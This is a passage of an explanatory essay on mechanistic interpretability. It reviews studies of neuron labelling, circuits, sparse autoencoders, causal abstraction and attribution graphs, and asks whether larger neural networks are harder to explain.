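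Neither argument settles whether real networks become harder to label as they grow. To find out, researchers have to compare networks of different sizes.

### Labelling single units

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. Each explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

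Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI said that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that the technique worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

These results support the claim that parts of larger networks are harder to label, but a low score has several possible causes. The neuron may respond to unrelated things, or to one thing that takes more than a short phrase to describe. GPT-4 may also have missed a good explanation. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's and that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations. Changing the network's activation function also improved scores, so at least part of the difficulty depends on the network's design.

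High scores are not entirely reliable either. One neuron responded to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

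Zimmermann and colleagues used human judges to study nine vision networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated it and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks.

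When the examples were real photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Participants did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest network. More training data made little difference either, although some networks had trained on 400 million images and others on about one million. Artificial images optimised to activate the unit were less helpful than photographs for every network on which they were tested.

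So there was no sign that larger networks had cleaner units, and little sign that they had worse ones. However, the task was very easy, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole image collection. When the researchers repeated the experiment on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, performance fell sharply, and with artificial examples it was close to chance. Participants could recognise the images that activated a unit most without understanding its usual behaviour, which might still get harder to understand as networks grow. The largest network also had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the networks differed in design as well as size.

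Brendel's group has since introduced an automated score for vision networks in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. The score makes it practical to test many more units without paying judges.

### Circuits in larger language models

Labelling every unit may not be the best way to explain a network. Some researchers choose one task and look for its circuit, the subset of parts and connections that they claim carries out the task. In language models, these parts are often attention heads (which copy information from one token's position to another) and layers of ordinary hidden units.

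Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used circuit analysis to study how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They could not have studied this ability in a much smaller version, because the one with 7 billion parameters was right only 26% of the time, compared with 68% for the full model and 25% for guessing.

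Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 heads and 13 layers of hidden units accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the letter of the correct answer. They then copied the activations of these 45 parts from a run on one question into a run on another. The model mostly gave the answer to the first question, and its accuracy recovered most of the way to normal. So existing methods for finding the important parts worked on a network of this size, although the 45 parts are only the last stage of the process. The researchers also studied only six subjects in which Chinchilla did well, and did not examine how it knows the facts.

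Lieberum and colleagues had more trouble saying what the parts do. One group of attention heads, which they called "correct letter" heads, attended to the letter beside the right answer and made the model more likely to output it. Each head compares a list of numbers from the final token with lists from earlier tokens. The researchers could compress these lists to three numbers each without harming performance on ordinary questions. They suspected that the three numbers encoded an item's position in a series, such as "second item".

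If so, labelling the options O, E, B and P instead of A, B, C and D should make no difference. But with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When the options were numbered, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla also did poorly on those questions. "Position in a list" is therefore a useful but incomplete label. There was no smaller network to compare, so we cannot tell whether it is incomplete because of the network's size.

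In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in Pythia language models of different sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. For each of four simple tasks, they used an automated method to score the connections by importance and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

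One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". From 160 million parameters upwards, the models did this in much the same way:

1. Some heads detect that a name has appeared before.
2. Other heads pass this information to the final position, which steers attention away from the repeated name.
3. A last group copies the remaining name into the answer, while another group makes the repeated name less likely.

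The models differed slightly. For example, the model with 160 million parameters lacked one of the types of head that the other models used to detect repetition. Larger models also tended to use more parts for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for both this task and making verbs agree with their subjects, 0.9 for choosing a later year, and 0.6 for choosing the right pronoun. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only a handful of models.

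For these tasks, a description of fixed length worked about as well for a larger network, even though it used more parts. The network with two copies of every unit was a similar case. The result may not extend to harder tasks. All but the smallest model became equally good at the four tasks, and Tigges and colleagues warn that tasks too hard for small models may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

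The description of the algorithm was also more stable than the labels on individual heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head learned to copy names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the algorithm's three steps stayed the same. A label based on that head's early behavior would have been wrong later in training. Circuits in larger models generally changed less during training, so larger models may be easier to study in this respect.

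### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Sparse autoencoders provide a way to measure how much of a network's behavior a description of a given size can capture, which researchers can't determine from circuits for a few tasks. Researchers have also largely switched from labeling single neurons to labeling the features these autoencoders find, because autoencoders can separate features that share the same neurons.

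A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the first network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In the triangle example, the hidden activations (−0.5, 0.87) are hard to interpret separately, but a dictionary with an entry for each of A, B and C can express them as "B, with a value of 1". The autoencoder learns the dictionary entries from the activations.

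Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version. For a list of activations x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here z has one number, called a latent, for each dictionary entry, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, and the b terms are biases. Training minimises

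L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of all the latents and multiplies the total by λ, which encourages the autoencoder to leave most of them at zero.

This penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's value even when it has found the right feature. Suppose one entry of length 1 should have a value of 1. If the autoencoder gives it the value a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at 0.9 instead of 1. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping only the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero.

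They trained such autoencoders on activations from GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the remaining error in terms of the number of latents n and the number active at once, k. With k = 32, their formula reduces to roughly

error = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

An error of 1 means that the reconstruction is no better than always using the average activations.

| Latents in the dictionary | Error from the formula, with 32 active |
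|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0.20 |

Doubling the dictionary removes only about 11% of the part of the error that can shrink, and halving that part takes about 70 times as many latents. The error floor of 0.20 is less certain because it comes from extending the fitted curve. Gao and colleagues suggested that it may reflect unstructured noise or other kinds of structure in the activations. There may be little left to explain if it is noise, but no dictionary of this kind would capture the other structure, however large it was.

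They also compared language models of different sizes within the GPT-4 family. With 32 active latents, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. This is the most direct evidence that a description of fixed size captures less of a larger network. It concerns activations at only one layer, near the end of the network. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so applying the trend to language models from 2026 requires extrapolation.

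How much the missing part seems to matter depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. This preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance on a common measure that uses setting all the activations to zero as its baseline. Zeroing them is so damaging that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By the measure Gao and colleagues preferred, GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute, so the dictionary left out a lot that GPT-4 normally uses.

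A small reconstruction error would not be enough for understanding either. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible list of activations. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but its entries would reveal no structure. The entries are useful only if each has a meaning that applies to many inputs.

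Gao and colleagues tried to describe each GPT-2 latent with short patterns of tokens. This was generally easier for dictionaries with more latents and fewer active at once, which suggests that adding latents can make each one simpler. But they warned that as latents become more specific, explanations are more likely to be too broad, like the one about "stop". Such explanations cover most of the cases in which the latent is active, but also many in which it isn't.

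Larger dictionaries also have more latents to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports using an automated system, in which language models write the explanations, on millions of latents from several models. EleutherAI, a research group, has described ways to score these explanations that take less compute and work even with faster, less capable models. Even if every label were right, someone reading one label a second without stopping would need about six months to read the labels for all 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary.

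## Testing whether a simple description is the right one, 2017 to 2026

Researchers who label the parts of a language model have no known correct labels to check theirs against, but they can test similar methods on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They ran a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors as it started up three video games.

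Computer science students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example by adding two stored numbers) and then fetches the next one. None of the methods recovered this functional abstraction, which describes the chip in terms of memory and addition without referring to transistors.

One method was to remove transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game, but those transistors help with simple operations such as addition and have no special connection to any game. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

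Recording the chip's activity was misleading in a similar way. How often a few transistors switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they plotted had no direct role in setting it. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. This correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, which holds results. But for one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Some of the six signals they used to summarise all the activity did match the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing, but those matches don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

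The experiment was a difficult test of the methods because starting up a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggested that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also thought that if someone could guess the right structure, testing it would be reasonably easy. Researchers who study small trained networks can often guess the structure and test it.

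### Modular addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

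We do something similar with a clock. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock, we can turn the hour hand from 300 degrees through another 90, which brings it to 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds angles too, in three steps:

1. The input weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle.
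2. The attention heads and hidden units combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns.

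With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. If k is 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. The network mainly uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. If we weight the five equally, the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by changing the network. They replaced the activations of 433 hidden units with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss (the measure of error in training) by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the output scores seriously hurt performance, but removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The description uses just ten directions in the hidden activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.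 Removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

This is much stronger evidence than a cluster diagram, because the description specifies what each stage computes and the network behaves as the description predicts when someone intervenes. The description also helped explain why grokking looks sudden. The network built the circular algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while it still performed poorly on new sums. Its performance improved only afterwards, as weight decay removed what it had memorised.

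### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to a transformer can lead it to add with a different algorithm. They trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. In one version, they fixed the attention heads so that both numbers always had equal weight. This network also placed numbers on circles and got every sum right, but it used what they called the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock algorithm above.

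The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On an ordinary clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both give 4. The midpoint of the first pair lies towards 2 o'clock and the midpoint of the second towards 8 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds to 4 has its midpoint on this line, so the network can find the answer from the line. To do this, it has to treat opposite directions alike, which requires only absolute values. Rectified units can calculate these easily, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply one input by the other.

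The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two points get farther apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores.

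Zhong and colleagues found signs of this weakness in the network with fixed attention. When they reduced its input code to one circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because each circle can work for pairs where the others are weak. A network with normal attention got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b.

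They also compared both formulas with the fixed-attention network's output scores, isolating one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. If they had tried only the Clock formula, they might have concluded that it was approximately right. A wrong description can fit fairly well, so it helps to test it against a specific alternative.

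When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher level of influence. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circular codes, as did 12% or less of those with two to four layers. The researchers left the other networks' algorithms for future work. So even for simple sums, we can explain some networks but not most.

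### A circuit for choosing a name

The task about John and Mary that Tigges and colleagues used to compare language models comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit behind the task in GPT-2 small and settled on 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The circuit follows much the same three steps as in the Pythia models, but they worked it out in more detail.

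In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the attention heads detect the repeated name by two routes. Some heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first and record its position. The longer route uses an earlier head, which marks the word after the first "John" as following that name, and a later head, which finds the mark. Four "S-inhibition" heads then pass on both the name and its position, but the position matters more. The heads that Wang and colleagues called "name movers" copy "Mary" to the output.

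Another group counteracts the name movers, making the model less likely to output "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculated that this prevents very large losses when the model is wrong.

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the signal that head sent to a chosen later part of the model with the signal it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for Mary dropped, the connection mattered. They measured this preference as the output score for Mary minus the score for John. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model, which preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

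This percentage ignores every word except the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, so the amount of successful behaviour to explain presumably depends on the prompts and the scoring.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. They measured faithfulness by |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average difference in scores, M is the full model and C is the circuit. A smaller value means a more faithful circuit. The value was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

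But a faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model has two separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, though the model uses both. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same parts are missing from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of parts of the circuit

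In the example with two circuits, let C be one of them and K all of its parts. Removing K leaves C unable to do anything, but the model still gets the answer from the other circuit, so C fails the test.

There are too many sets to test them all. The differences were small when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time, but when they searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful and did about as badly in the search.

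They had already found one reason why removing parts can be misleading. When they removed all the name movers, the difference in scores fell by only 5%, because backup heads that did not normally do this job took over. The circuit therefore describes well how the intact model performs most of the task, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do once parts are removed.

The circuit also led to a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the right name by detecting repetition, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. They admitted that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. Even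 so, the result supports the account in a way that matching the original outputs could not.

### Causal abstraction and interchange tests

Each of these studies used its own set of interventions. The theory of causal abstraction gives a general definition of what they were looking for. It treats both the network N and the simple description H as causal models, in which some variables determine others and an investigator can set any variable by force. A map τ translates a state of the network into values of the variables in H, and a second map ω translates interventions. H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every intervention I on the network that has a counterpart in H,

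τ(N after I) = H after ω(I)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the simple description.

This equation alone doesn't show where the network holds each variable in H, so *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also defines a stricter version, constructive causal abstraction. It assigns each variable in H its own group of network variables and puts any unused network variables in a leftover group. A separate map takes each assigned group to the values of its variable in H, and the map must reach every value.

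The AI researcher Atticus Geiger and his colleagues developed a practical test, the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats as central to putting this kind of research on a causal footing. Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first stores s = x + y and then adds z. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activation that supposedly holds s. According to the hypothesis, it represents 9.
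2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace that activation with the recorded one.
3. Compare the output with the prediction of the hypothesis, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

The network normally outputs 6 for 1, 2, 3, so an output of 12 after the swap is evidence that the activation holds something like s and that the rest of the network uses it. But a single swap is not enough to establish this, because a network in which the chosen unit holds something else could also output 12.

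| What the unit actually holds | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| x + y, but the output ignores this unit | 6 | 6 |

The second swap separates x + y from y + z, but the first does not, because 4, 5 and 6 are each 3 higher than 1, 2 and 3. The last row is another case of a unit that carries information the network doesn't use.

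*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps for which the network and the simple description give the same output. A useless unit will score well on this measure if most swaps should leave the answer unchanged. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related, therefore focused on swaps that should change the answer.

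A variable may also be spread over several units. Suppose that two hidden units hold

u = 0.6s + 0.8z and v = 0.8s − 0.6z

and that the output is 1.4u + 0.2v, which equals s + z. Swapping u alone from 4, 5, 6 into 1, 2, 3 gives 14.4, and swapping v alone gives 6.6. However, 0.6u + 0.8v is exactly s. If we change the activations so that only this combination takes its value from the other run, u becomes 7.8, v becomes 5.4 and the output is 12.

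Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these between runs and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the outputs match the hypothesis as often as possible.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used a version of this method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca followed an English instruction to play a "price tagging" game, which involves deciding whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers wrote four causal models of how Alpaca might do this. All four solved the game perfectly, so the researchers could not tell from correct answers which one was right. For example, a model could check each limit separately or check how far the price is from the midpoint. The researchers swapped the true-or-false values in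 the middle of the calculation between pairs of examples, both in the causal model and along the matching directions in Alpaca. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this work with making interchange tests practical beyond small, controlled settings.

### Many descriptions that pass

Passing these tests would settle which description is right if only one description could pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined networks small enough that they could list the candidate descriptions. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute exclusive-or. The two hand-built networks described earlier solved the same task by different algorithms, but this was a single network with fixed weights.

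They first removed parts of the network and looked for circuits that still computed exclusive-or. They found 85, with an average of about 536 interpretations each as a series of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that passed every interchange test. They found such places for both algorithms, 159 in total.

A circuit can have several interpretations because an investigator has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. With a cutoff of 0.3 the unit computes OR, and with a cutoff of 0.7 it computes AND.

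Several algorithms can also pass the interchange tests even when no cutoff has to be chosen. Suppose the network for adding three numbers has three hidden units that hold x, y and z, and an output unit that adds them in one step. If we treat the first two units as a group that represents x + y, every swap gives the predicted result. For example, if the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, replacing the 1 and 2 in the first two units with 4 and 5 gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Treating the last two units as a group that represents y + z works equally well. Both descriptions predict these swaps correctly, but the network adds all three numbers at once, so neither is right about what it adds first.

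The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

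These numbers probably exaggerate the practical problem. Exclusive-or has only four distinct inputs, which leaves few observations for ruling out explanations. Some of the circuits may also be parts of a redundant mechanism, and a completeness test like the one Wang and colleagues used might reject many of them. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

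One reply they considered is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps us predict or control the network. This seems right for some purposes. If two descriptions of a name-choosing circuit both predict which sentences it will get wrong, either may be good enough. This reply is less satisfactory if we want to know which algorithm the network uses, especially if the descriptions make different predictions for new inputs. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments that did not narrow the choice to one. They also suggested requiring a description to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving parts out.

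### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised a more basic objection. Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations and similar linear changes of coordinates, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. They proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that does the task, under five assumptions:

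1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output results from at least some activations.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why this is possible. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its pattern and put whatever value the algorithm needs into one of the new coordinates. Swapping that value between runs usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The map can then translate this combination into activations that make the network give the required answer, so the map is in effect carrying out the algorithm.

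Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on small networks in one experiment. The networks received two pairs of number lists and had to answer yes if the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third. With non-linear maps, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the map. The non-linear maps reached more than 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

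For language models, the hypothesis was that a model records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two, and answers with the other name. The non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models from the Pythia family. An untrained model cannot do the task, so this accuracy is no evidence of how a trained one does it.

Not every attempt worked. For the task with four lists, one of the algorithms copied the first list and calculated the answer from there, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to maps that were not powerful enough. They proved that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. But they measured accuracy on examples held back from training, so the successful maps had not just memorised individual swaps.

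### Which limits on the mapping are justified

One response is to limit how complex the mapping can be, and the same experiments provide some support for this. With linear maps, the accuracy for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters started well below perfect and rose during training, much as the model's ability to do the task did. A linear map is too simple to perform most of the task's computation itself, so a high score with one is better evidence about the network than a high score with a more complex map.

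But limiting the map to a linear one assumes that networks represent variables as directions, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. A linear map may miss a variable that is encoded in a more complicated way, but a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to choose how complicated the map should be. Researchers had a similar unresolved argument about probes, small networks trained to predict a property from another network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property itself, even if the network being studied never uses it.

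*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes limiting maps to linear ones that never increase the length of an activation vector. This seems sensible, because a map without such a limit could magnify a faint trace of a variable and make it look important. However, the limit would not resolve the ambiguity in the network that adds x, y and z in one step, since both groupings there use the activations as they are.

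*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by finding parasite features, which combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in the hypothesis. The study gives theoretical conditions under which this can happen, and its experiments show that it does for some linear maps. In one example, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs do not depend on gender. Finding a parasite doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, because the network may represent it non-linearly. The study therefore recommends harder tasks, and more flexible maps when simple ones fail.

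The Pythia experiments suggest a control for flexible maps, which is to fit the same kind of map, with the same number of examples, to a copy of the network with random weights. If the hypothesis scores as well on the random copy, the score is not evidence about what the trained network learned. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps pass this check and the most flexible maps fail it. But parasite features can arise from what a network has learned, so an untrained copy may not reveal them. To detect them, researchers need inputs that separate a parasite feature from the real variable it imitates, such as sentences in which the subject's gender and number vary independently.

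## Explaining language models with a college education, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, language models were passing professional exams such as the bar exam, and later models are much stronger. Something close to Dyer's college-educated network now exists, so we can ask how well anyone understands it.

Large language models don't match Dyer's network exactly. Companies train them in months, whereas Dyer allowed twenty years. His network was also uniform, while designers divide a transformer into attention layers and layers of ordinary hidden units. But nobody designs the parts Dyer wanted for role binding or for finding counterexamples, so these models are closer to his "connectoplasm" than to the networks he recommended.

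Companies also train the models in stages. Pretraining on huge collections of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, companies train the base model further to answer as a helpful assistant. An explanation of what the base model learned may therefore miss some of the finished model's behaviour.

One reasonable test of an explanation of such a model is whether it correctly predicts behavior researchers had not already seen.

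### Features and the connections between them

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activations as a few active features. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. Willison (2024), a software developer, picked out three of the autoencoders' features that concern flattery: one for empathetic agreement ("yeah, me too"), one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise.

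A label such as "sycophantic praise" describes when a feature is active. To explain why the model flatters someone, we would also need to know what activates the feature and what the feature changes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs to trace these connections for one prompt at a time. The method has six steps:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers of hidden units. It has many more features than the model has hidden units, but only a few are active at once. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
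2. Run the original model on a prompt and record where its attention heads attend. Substitute the features for the hidden units, keep the attention fixed, and add error terms to make up any remaining difference.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
5. Group features with related meanings by hand and label the groups.
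6. Suppress or replace a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing the attention makes the third step simple, because each feature's total input is then a sum of separate contributions. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of all the direct paths from s to t. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2. A "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.6 contributes 1.8, and the error terms contribute −0.3. The total is 3.5, so "say Austin" is active. If researchers set "Texas" to 0, the total falls to 1.5 and "say Austin" turns off.

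This example simplifies a graph from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or first identified the state as Texas. The graph contained both a route through Texas and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

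Lindsey and colleagues then ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland, which is in California, in place of Dallas, and noted which features represented the state. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these California features, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is an interchange test of the kind used on smaller networks. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

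### What the graphs predicted and what they missed

When a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to end the second line with "habit" instead. The researchers had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to start the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

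They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not plan, or it may plan words for which the transcoder lacks features.

On the prompt "36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. When they looked for other text that activated it, they found academic citations. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9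 = 18.

The same feature unexpectedly helps with sums and with the dates of journal articles. This suggests that the feature's label describes an operation the model uses in different settings, though the researchers didn't find out how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

The method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the researchers chose which cases to present. Their estimate therefore doesn't measure how much of the model anyone understands.

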